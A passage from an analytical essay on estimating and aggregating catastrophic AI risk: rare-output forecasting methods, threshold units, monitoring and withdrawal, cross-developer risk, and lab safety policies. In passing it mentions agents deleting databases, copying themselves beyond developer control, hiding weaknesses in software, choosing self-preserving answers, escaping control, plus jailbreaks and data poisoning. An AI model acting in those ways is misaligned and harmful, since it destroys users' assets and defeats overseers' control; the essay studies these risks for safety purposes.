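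When the model is an agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with tools and little supervision, a failure can cause harm without a criminal having to read the output and act on it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the examples of an agent deleting a company's live database or making an irreversible payment. Most such failures would be far from catastrophic, but a single failure might be catastrophic if the agent controls a power grid or can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

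Even then, people or software may contain the failure in time. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) models a system that moves at random between being safe, compromised, detected, contained and recovered, but can also enter a catastrophic state that it can't leave. The model gives the probability of reaching that state by a chosen time, with and without controls. In the paper's example of a warehouse robot, controls cut the chance of a catastrophic failure within three-quarters of a second from about 77% to 51%. The inputs are default values rather than measurements, so only the method is of interest. It shows why c depends on how quickly someone can respond.

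### Forecasting failures that tests don't show

The formulas require a value for p, which a developer can't get by counting failures if none appear in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They measured how often very small language models, given random strings of text or code, would predict a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could find the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They then tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing each method only about 65,000 runs.

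One approach was importance sampling, which samples inputs likely to produce the rare token and then corrects for oversampling them. Another fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and used the distribution's tail to estimate the probability of the rare token. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if the search finds some inputs that trigger the event. Developers also care about more than single tokens.

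In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a question closer to the one a developer faces: if a few hundred test queries produce no dangerous answers, how likely is at least one among 100,000 similar queries?

They start from what they call the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query afresh. A query that gets a refusal in testing may still have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer next time. The researchers measure this probability for every test query and convert it to a score:

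ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, partly by analogy with the way language models improve with more training. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then far enough into a Gumbel tail

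log S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit it to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the point where S equals 1/n. The score at that point is roughly the score of the worst query among n, and they convert it back into that query's elicitation probability.

For example, suppose the worst 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the worst 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. From the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend holds, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

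The extended line can also show what fraction of queries will exceed a given probability, or the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-exposure formula with a different p for each query. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

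They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and the aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of every harmful answer.

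The forecasts of the worst query were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 230. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average of 50, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries were wrong by a factor of about 20.

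The method did better in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the average error was a factor of about 1.5. It also did well at predicting when a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

Errors of this size are tolerable in an early warning but not when certifying that a model is safe. If a developer forecasts a one-in-1,000 chance of some dangerous output and is off by a factor of 50, the true chance could be 5%. The forecasts also reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has checked. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did,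 which attackers who adapt to the model's refusals won't do.

Since then researchers have mainly improved the measurements that such a forecast needs. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any answer that an automated judge classifies as harmful, instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. They change a model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample from this unsafe version, and divide the weight of each harmful answer by how many times likelier the change made it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of those answers is 1,000 times likelier than in the original model, the original model's rate is one in 10,000. They can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used results from 30% of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The predictions had good accuracy,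 but the second group was only about twice as large as the first, so the test hardly measured how well the method extrapolates.

Yang and colleagues estimate the chances of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. They did this for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in the setting where estimates were easiest to check, the method was over 800 times more efficient than random sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes combining a different sampling method with Jones and colleagues' extrapolation. When Yang and colleagues tried that sampling method, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

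A method that misses some of the ways a failure can happen will underestimate its probability, and the estimate may still look stable. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used Wu and Hilton's small models and found that methods that search for inputs often estimated the rarest probabilities as zero, while another method tended to overestimate them. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. The penalty should be heavy for a possible catastrophe, because a developer is likely to do nothing if the estimate is zero.

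By 2026, researchers could measure the chance of a one-in-a-billion output in a small model if they knew what to look for. This is progress in estimating p, but it doesn't help with c.

### Which unit should a threshold use?

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) chance of causing a catastrophe each time it answers a query, and a billion people each send it 1,000 queries a year. If the queries are independent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about one in a trillion for each user's queries, but about one in a thousand across all users.

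| Unit | Queries covered | Chance of causing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 1 in a quadrillion |
| One user for a year | 1,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| The whole model for a year | 1 trillion | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The whole model over three years | 3 trillion | About 3 in 1,000 |

This model would meet a limit of one in a trillion per query with a factor of 1,000 to spare, but it would exceed a limit of one in 10,000 per year by a factor of ten. A developer that could choose the unit after seeing the estimate could therefore get almost any model to pass.

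Limits per user are a poor fit because most victims of a catastrophe would be people other than the user. A regulator could instead limit each person's chance of dying. If the catastrophe in the example would kill a million people at random out of eight billion, each person's risk is about one in eight million a year. That is below the one in a million a year that British nuclear regulation treats as broadly acceptable, yet the expected number of deaths from the model would be 1,000 a year.

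Limits per model have a different weakness, which is that the yearly risk they allow depends on how often a company replaces its model. If a company may run a one-in-1,000 risk over each model's lifetime, it can run about two in 1,000 a year by replacing its model every six months, or about four in 1,000 by replacing it every three. A model with published weights has no definite lifetime, since people can keep using copies after the developer has replaced it. A constant risk of one in 1,000 a year comes to about 5% over 50 years.

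A yearly limit on the combined risk from everything a developer has in use seems the best choice for catastrophes, because it tracks the public's total exposure. Engineers still need a limit per query or per task to design safeguards, and they can get one by dividing the yearly limit by the expected number of uses. If use then grows tenfold, the limit per use has to fall to a tenth of what it was.

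Developers could object that a yearly limit is unfair to widely used models. Ten times as many queries may bring ten times the benefit, so the balance of risk and benefit for each query stays the same. This is a fair reason to allow a more useful model more total risk, but someone should make that decision openly. A per-query limit lets total risk grow with use without anyone having to decide that it should. Benefits also may not keep pace with use, since the extra queries may be worth less than the early ones.

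Exposure can grow without any change to the model. If a company expands access to its model from 10 million people to a billion, the yearly risk may rise a hundredfold while every capability test gives the same result. The risk of misuse by a few capable groups would rise much less, unless wider access brings in more of those groups.

Longer tasks also raise the total risk. If an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of a dangerous failure with each action, the risk is one in 100 million for a task of ten actions and one in 100,000 for a task of 10,000 actions. Both tasks may begin with one request, so a limit per query would treat them alike. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. That trend comes mostly from new models, but users can also give an existing model longer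 tasks or connect it to more tools.

The risk of a task doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to its length, because an agent may correct an early mistake before it causes harm, or build on the mistake until it does. A risk limit per hour of autonomous work, like aviation's limit per flight-hour, would handle long tasks better than a limit per query. However, an agent can do far more in an hour than a person can, and the hours would still need to be added up to find the total risk across a deployment.

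### Can a developer stop after the first failure?

The formulas assume that the developer keeps the model running whatever happens. But the developer can monitor the model and withdraw or repair it when something goes wrong, which works well for many harms. With the flaw that causes one failure in a million uses, a developer that notices the first failure and withdraws the model within the next ten million uses can expect about 11 failures instead of 1,000. That gives the developer more than three days to act at a billion uses a year, but only about 14 minutes at a billion uses a day.

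Withdrawing a model after it fails doesn't change the chance of the first failure, so it helps only when that failure is bearable. It works well for harms that are individually small, quick to appear and reversible, such as wrong refunds or deleted files that have a backup. After a large but detectable harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power company for a day, withdrawing the model could prevent a second attack but not undo the first.

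Withdrawing a model once harm is discovered does little to prevent a pandemic. The person who received the dangerous answer might spend a year in a laboratory before anyone knew, and by then the model could have given similar answers to others. Even after the outbreak, investigators might never connect it to the model. Sabotage could also go unnoticed, because important software can seem to work even if an agent has hidden a weakness in it. And a developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw them.

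Developers could reply that they can act on warning signs before a catastrophe happens. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use, which would show how close a model is getting to a dangerous output. Suppose one dangerous answer in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe and monitors catch one dangerous answer in 100. On average, the developer will catch the first after about 100 such answers, when the accumulated chance of a catastrophe is about 1%. If the developer then permanently fixes the problem, the risk stops growing.

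This is the strongest argument for relying on monitoring, but it depends on the monitors working and on dangerous failures giving some warning. Anthropic took eleven months to notice its missing biological filters because the logging was off too. Even with good monitoring, about 100 people in the example would already have a dangerous answer, and fixing the problem later would not undo that.

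## Do risks accepted separately by several developers add up?

Each safety framework covers one company, but the public lives with the risk from all of them. Imagine ten developers that each accept a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe through an accident of their own, such as a model escaping control. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%

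If ten developers each accept a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The world could face this risk even if every developer stayed within its limit every year. An eleventh developer with the same limit would add nearly another 0.1 percentage point a year, and none of the first ten would have to reconsider its own decisions.

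If the accidents are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe changes, but it can't be higher than the ten risks added together (1%) or lower than the largest of them (0.1%).

### Attackers can choose their model

The risk of misuse depends on which models other companies offer, because an attacker needs only one, whereas the risk of an accident at one company doesn't depend much on whether others exist. Suppose again that 100 groups in the world have the people and equipment for a biological attack. Nine developers have safeguards that leave each group a one-in-a-million chance of success in a year, and the tenth has weaker ones that leave a one-in-10,000 chance. If every group uses the tenth model, the total risk is about 1% a year, and it stays there even if one of the nine cautious developers makes its model ten times safer or withdraws it. If the tenth developer matches the other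 nine, the total falls to about one in 10,000.

Adding up the developers' estimates can also count the same attackers several times. If all ten had the weaker safeguards, each could calculate that 100 groups using its model would create a 1% risk. The sum would be 10%, but each developer would be counting the same 100 groups, so the true total is closer to 1%.

The combined risk could be somewhat higher than 1%, because attackers can try more than one model. If each of ten models has an independent 10% chance of answering a dangerous question, an attacker who asks all ten has a 65% chance of getting an answer. Kasirzadeh points out that attackers might also combine models that testers have shown to be safe individually. One model might supply some harmless-looking chemistry, and another might explain how to scale it up.

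Real attackers don't always know which model has the weakest safeguards, and that model may not be capable enough for the attack. If the models with published weights are a year behind the best ones, safeguards at the leading companies keep the newest abilities from attackers for about a year. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare vaccines. One company's caution therefore matters most when its model can do something that no other model can.

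One developer's caution can also spread to others. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic says that some companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. The example of the 100 groups doesn't include this effect, because in it each developer's safeguards stay the same whatever the others do.

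### Failures with a shared cause

Developers can also fail together. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and Trout and colleagues divide its sources into single points of failure, correlated failures and systemic failures.

A single point of failure is something that many systems depend on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so a failure at one of them could disable agents from many companies at once. Researchers also found a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customers' data. A supplier's deliberate changes can cause problems too. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, and every business that relied on the model got the change. OpenAI reversed it a week later, after many people found the model sycophantic.

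Correlated failures happen when one trigger affects otherwise separate systems. A universal jailbreak might work on models from several developers. Attackers might poison training data that several developers collect, or exploit a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use to connect to tools. These are the most worrying shared causes when adding up risks across developers, because they can occur even if the developers have no supplier in common. So far, such attacks have appeared only in research demonstrations, and Trout and colleagues know of none that persisted or caused a major loss. Companies also rebuild much of their software every few months, so a shared flaw may not last long. Many businesses keep a second provider's model in reserve, which helps if the first provider fails but not if the same jailbreak works on both.

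Systemic failures come from systems reacting to one another. In early 2023, users prompted Microsoft's Bing Chat to play an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. This feedback loop did little harm, but nobody had designed or foreseen it. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

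A shared cause changes the arithmetic for the ten developers, even if each still has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year.

| Cause of each developer's risk | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | About 1% | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Half separate, half shared | About 0.55% | About 0.05% |
| One shared cause | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every row averages one failure per hundred years. As with copies of a single model, the last row is the safest if one failure would be a catastrophe, and the most dangerous if society could cope with one failure but not ten at once.

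If developers assess risk with the same methods, their estimates can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the standard tests miss a dangerous ability, in which case each developer's true risk is 1% a year instead of 0.1%. If accidents are otherwise independent, the overall chance of a catastrophe across ten developers rises from 1% a year to about 1.9%.

### The moving baseline

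Attackers can choose among available models, so a developer has a reason to judge a new model by its marginal risk. But small increases accumulate if the baseline moves with each release. If every new model raises the risk by 10% over the last, ten releases raise it by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, though each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. The risk grows faster if developers compare themselves with the best model from any company. Ten companies that each release two models a year make twenty releases, enough to raise the risk by a factor of 6.7 in a year. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biological help to novices avoids this problem.

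Marginal risks also don't add up to the total. Suppose two models are equally dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year as long as attackers can use either one. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers use the other and the risk stays at 1%, so each model has a marginal risk of zero. If both developers withdraw their models, the whole 1% disappears. Yet each developer can truthfully excuse keeping its model available by saying that attackers would otherwise use the other one.

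Older industries allow a similar trade on stricter terms. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an operator may accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer that relies on marginal risk only has to show that someone else is already dangerous, and doesn't have to reduce any risk itself.

### Could a lone pause make the world less safe?

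The best argument for considering competitors is that a careful developer who stops may leave the market to careless ones. Suppose a careful company creates a 0.1% yearly risk and a careless one with the same number of users creates 0.5%, for a total of about 0.6%. If the careful company stops and the other's risk grows in proportion to its use, the total rises to 1% if all the users switch and falls to 0.5% if none do. Stopping increases the total risk if more than a fifth of them switch. The careful company may also lose the money, staff and access to advanced models that it needs for safety research.

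This argument is sound only if the rival really is more dangerous. If each company creates a 0.1% risk, the total stays at 0.2% even if every user switches, and it falls if any don't. Most companies probably believe they are the careful one, and a company deciding whether to pause judges for itself whether its rival is more dangerous.

A pause can also influence other people. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signalled that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted joint action. The two-company example leaves this out too.

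Recent events show that a leading company can pause at least briefly. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September it suspended training and testing of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position, as РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports. OpenAI has since called for common capability thresholds, partly so that cautious companies don't lose business to less cautious ones. A pause of weeks is weak evidence about whether a company could pause for a year, because far more users and staff might leave in that time.

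### Anthropic's change of principle

Until February 2026, Anthropic limited the absolute risk from its own models. It promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in 2024, made this exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also press the American government to regulate.

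Williams and Freund explain that under the third version, Anthropic starts with safeguards it thinks it can achieve alone, and adopts stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strict safeguards that it might relax if its rivals didn't match them. Anthropic had also committed to making security for future models strong enough to stop a state from stealing their weights, but now only recommends this to the industry. It kept the safeguards it already had in place.

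Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons for the change when it announced the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. This left it with a weak case for asking other companies to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build, since the research institute RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not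 to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the response could have been very expensive.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development apply only to models that cross its threshold for automated research. For its other models, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and comparable in cost, but it won't necessarily delay development while it does so.

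This leaves out the case of a close rival with weaker safeguards. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls that the most likely scenario and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. The omission looks deliberate, since this situation led Anthropic to change its policy. Anthropic says in general terms that it would consider pausing in other cases, so it could decide to be cautious but hasn't promised to.

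Anthropic has to be more open when it relies on marginal risk. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, its Risk Report must cover four further subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
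- what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

These rules are good because they make the company state its argument where others can challenge it. But they depend on Anthropic's own judgement of whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether marginal risk played a "major role". Anthropic would also have to judge the industry's total risk without knowing much about its competitors' test results.

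### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic's old policy, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its strict safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

The clause's two conditions, that overall risk doesn't increase and that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's, are easier to meet than they seem. If a rival's model gives each of the 100 groups a one-in-10,000 chance of success, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards until each group's chance with its model rose from one in a million to one in 20,000. The total would stay at about 1%, because attackers would still prefer the rival's model, and OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's. But if the rival then improved its safeguards to one in a million, attackers would turn to OpenAI's model and the total would be 0.5%,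 fifty times what it would have been if OpenAI had changed nothing. OpenAI would need to restore its safeguards as soon as the rival improved. The reasoning also applies only to misuse, because a careless rival doesn't make an accident with OpenAI's own model any less likely.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's new one. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, it recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if other developers didn't adopt them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike Anthropic, it didn't list situations in which it promised to delay.

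### Critics and defenders

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's change but later accepted most of it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it won't keep. If Anthropic had retained the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the Risk Reports. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open, and they think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

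thezvi is less forgiving. Anthropic presents its recommendations as what the whole industry must do to keep catastrophic risk low, so a company that does less is, by Anthropic's own account, not doing enough. He also objects that each company would decide whether its own argument for safety was strong. Even readers who trust Anthropic to do this, he suggests, may not trust all its competitors.

The defenders are right that a promise with a wide exception gave less protection than it seemed to. But Anthropic has loosened a limit on one part of the total risk before anyone has set a limit on the total. Until somebody does, every company can use the argument that safety is a collective problem to justify doing less, and the argument doesn't oblige any of them to do more.

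### Who could keep the total?

Anthropic thinks that third parties should decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems, and whether their arguments are good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards so that developers don't seek out the weakest. This would be much better than self-assessment, but it wouldn't add up the risks from different developers. A third party could approve ten sound arguments, each showing a risk of 0.1% a year, without anyone noticing that the combined risk was about 1% a year.

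A regulator is the most obvious candidate to add up these risks. The EU's AI Office already receives reports from the developers who signed the code of practice, and California receives summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models. Each document covers one developer's models. Officials would struggle to combine the documents, because the European code accepts ratings in words, such as "moderate" or "low", which can't be added.

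To estimate the total risk, a regulator would need every developer to use the same definition of catastrophe and give a range for its yearly probability. It would also need to know how much people use each model, which attackers could switch between models, and which suppliers and tests the developers share. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers disclose little about use and often don't make clear how they combine the different risks of a single system. Regulators are therefore far from being able to estimate a total for the industry, and no single regulator will have authority over every developer.

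Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than letting companies choose their own. This is a good precedent for a regulator's authority, but it is less helpful on measurement, because aviation authorities can count flights and crashes.

Standards bodies could supply the common format. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) already publishes standards on risk management, but those for AI mainly concern systems built for one purpose. A new standard could define a unit, such as the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and explain how to report uncertainty. But standards bodies don't collect developers' results and can't require developers to share them.

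The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on thresholds, have test results, usage figures and records of near misses that outsiders lack. They also have commercial reasons to hide these from one another. An industry forum can't count the risk from companies that haven't joined, and the public would have to trust the companies that create the risk to calculate the total.

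Insurers have a financial reason to look for overlaps, because they could have to pay for many failures at once. Trout and colleagues say insurers currently protect themselves by excluding some shared failures and limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars. Nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depend on the same model providers, cloud companies or tools. American law lets insurers pool their claims data without breaking competition rules, but they have often kept valuable data to themselves. Trout and colleagues are still hopeful, because by the 1970s insurers of nuclear plants were rating incidents remarkably accurately with very little data. The insurers' own engineers and frequent inspections probably explain that accuracy.

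Insurers have little reason to account for the worst outcomes, though. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether a disaster kills 100 people or 100 million. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance can't cover disasters on that scale, and suggest other arrangements, including government support and a mutual insurer for frontier developers. Each developer in a mutual would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to inspect their safeguards. These inspections could produce better information about shared weaknesses than any regulator has now.

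A regulator still seems the best choice to keep the total, with help from the others. Trout and colleagues argue that developers won't volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, and that only governments can fix this. Even a crude total would be useful. If ten developers each reported a yearly risk of between 0.01% and 1%, the sum would be between 0.1% and about 10%. That range is too wide to enforce a limit, but it would show officials which developers' uncertainty to investigate first. Dividing a limit among the developers would be a separate, harder task.

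### Small harms that combine

Kasirzadeh separately argues that widespread automation in many areas could cause smaller harms that add up to a catastrophe, even if no single AI system threatens one. For example, a power grid might survive losing 5% of its supply but collapse if it lost 15%. If three agents from different developers each made a mistake that took 5% offline on the same evening, together they would cause a blackout.

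This is mainly a problem with severity thresholds. A developer could lower the probability it accepts to one in a billion and still ignore such mistakes, even if they were almost certain, because none of them alone causes enough harm to count. To include them, a regulator would have to lower the severity threshold, add up smaller harms over a period, or study how they interact. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating many models together, but warns that the results might not carry over to the real world and that nobody should rely on simulation alone.

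The evidence for her claim is thin so far, since the strange behaviour researchers have seen among interacting agents hasn't lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. It is easier to show that the final harm can far exceed the initial damage. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance similarly halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

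## Is it ever right to treat a small enough probability as zero?

Someone could accept this arithmetic about users and developers and still think some probabilities are too small to bother with. Under the de minimis principle, it is reasonable to treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

Some versions of the de minimis principle set the cut-off for ignoring a risk by its probability alone, and others by its probability multiplied by its harm. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects after weighing it against a medicine's large benefits, whereas the de minimis principle excludes a risk before any weighing starts.

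The practical case for the principle is that attention is limited. A walk to the shops carries a small chance of being killed by a car, but it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper, as Francis observes in a summary of work on tiny probabilities. Regulators have a similar problem. According to Fiksel in *De Minimis Risk*, American statutes often make absolute demands that nobody can realistically satisfy, which has made low-level risks hard to regulate. A cut-off lets officials stop pursuing ever smaller risks. It can also save them a full comparison of costs and benefits, since ignoring tiny risks gives the same answer if they cost far more to remove than larger ones.

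### The one-in-a-million convention

People have proposed very different cut-offs. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, recounts that the French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 on similar grounds. One difficulty with Buffon's cut-off is that repeated risks add up, so a man who runs that risk every day has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year.

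The modern figure of one in a million comes from the regulation of substances that cause cancer. In 1961 Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute suggested that a risk of one in 100 million could count as "virtual safety". The Food and Drug Administration proposed that figure in 1973 for drug residues in meat, then settled on one in a million in 1977. The number then spread. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* quotes World Health Organization guidance that gives one in a million as an example of a negligible risk, but also an American report that uses one in 100,000. Under the classification in *Air Pollution in Kazakhstan and Its Health Risk Assessment*, a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less needs no reduction but does need periodic monitoring, so officials there don't quite treat it as zero.

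The figure is a convention with no known deeper basis. Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss work by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a risk of one in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger. He preferred a vague limit, which at least leaves some risks clearly below it. He also rejected the idea that a risk is negligible if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, because some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious.

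Another proposal was to ignore harms that science can't detect. Suppose a substance raises people's chance of dying from a particular cause by half a percentage point. Investigators can identify the victims if almost nobody died of that cause before. If 10% already did, the substance kills just as many people, but investigators can't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation.

The convention also concerns one person's risk of getting cancer over a lifetime. If all 330 million people in a country faced a one-in-a-million risk, about 330 of them would get cancer because of it, or four or five a year. A regulator might reasonably tolerate this. It doesn't follow that the regulator should ignore the same chance of an event that would kill 100,000 people at once.

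### Parfit's nuclear engineer

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a letter to a journal, made the classic case against ignoring small chances. He was replying to writers who thought that a person who wants to do the most good has no reason to vote. Parfit took an estimate that one vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were then about 200 million Americans. If the better candidate would bring each of them an average benefit b, and voting costs c, the expected gain from voting is

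(200 million × b) / 100 million − c = 2b − c

Voting is therefore worthwhile if the average benefit is more than half its cost. The chance of one vote deciding the election is tiny, but the number of people affected makes up for it.

Parfit's other example was about accidents. He accepted that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Most of us believe the engineer would not be irrational. Parfit added that it isn't plausible to claim that "a very tiny chance is no chance at all".

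*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) lists ignoring small chances as one of five mistakes in moral mathematics, and extends an earlier example to chances that people take many times. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, and the designers ignore chances that small. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each, they would run the risk 100,000 times a day and should expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

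The two halves of the argument rest on different assumptions. The first holds only if a chance of killing a million people matters roughly in proportion to the number of deaths, which some philosophers deny for extreme cases. The second relies only on adding up probabilities, so even someone who is sure that a one-in-a-million chance deserves no thought has to give some thought to a million such chances.

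### How a risk disappears when someone divides it

Suppose an analyst who ignores any probability below one in a million lists 1,000 mutually exclusive routes to the same catastrophe, each with a one-in-ten-million chance. The analyst ignores every route, although together they have a one-in-10,000 chance, a hundred times the cut-off. A colleague who sorts the same routes into ten groups of 100 gives each group a one-in-100,000 chance, and so counts them all. The rule therefore lets a more detailed analysis remove a risk from the assessment without reducing the danger, and a company could choose its categories to get that result.

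Pruss (2022) describes an extreme case in which a computer picks a whole number at random between −1 and, say, ten million, and pays the player that many dollars. The player can lose at most a dollar and wins about $5 million on average. But each result has a chance of less than one in ten million, so a player who ignores any chance below that cut-off ignores every possible result. The player could instead ignore results only until their combined probability reaches the cut-off. Pruss objects that this doesn't settle which results to ignore, and starting with the smallest prizes gives a different answer from starting with the largest.

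Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if the person choosing has no preference between them. This works for the 1,000 routes if they all do equal harm. It fails if every route kills a slightly different number of people, because each is then a separate outcome again.

Ignoring an unlikely possibility altogether has other odd consequences. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who do this become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one with the same probability.

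### Lundgren and Stefánsson's dilemma

Any sensible cut-off for ignoring a risk has to depend on how many people face it. Lundgren and Stefánsson compare a population of 100 with an imaginary one of 10²⁰. If each of the 100 people had a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, probably nobody would die. If each of the 10²⁰ people had a one-in-a-trillion chance, which Peterson thought everyone would call negligible, about 100 million would die.

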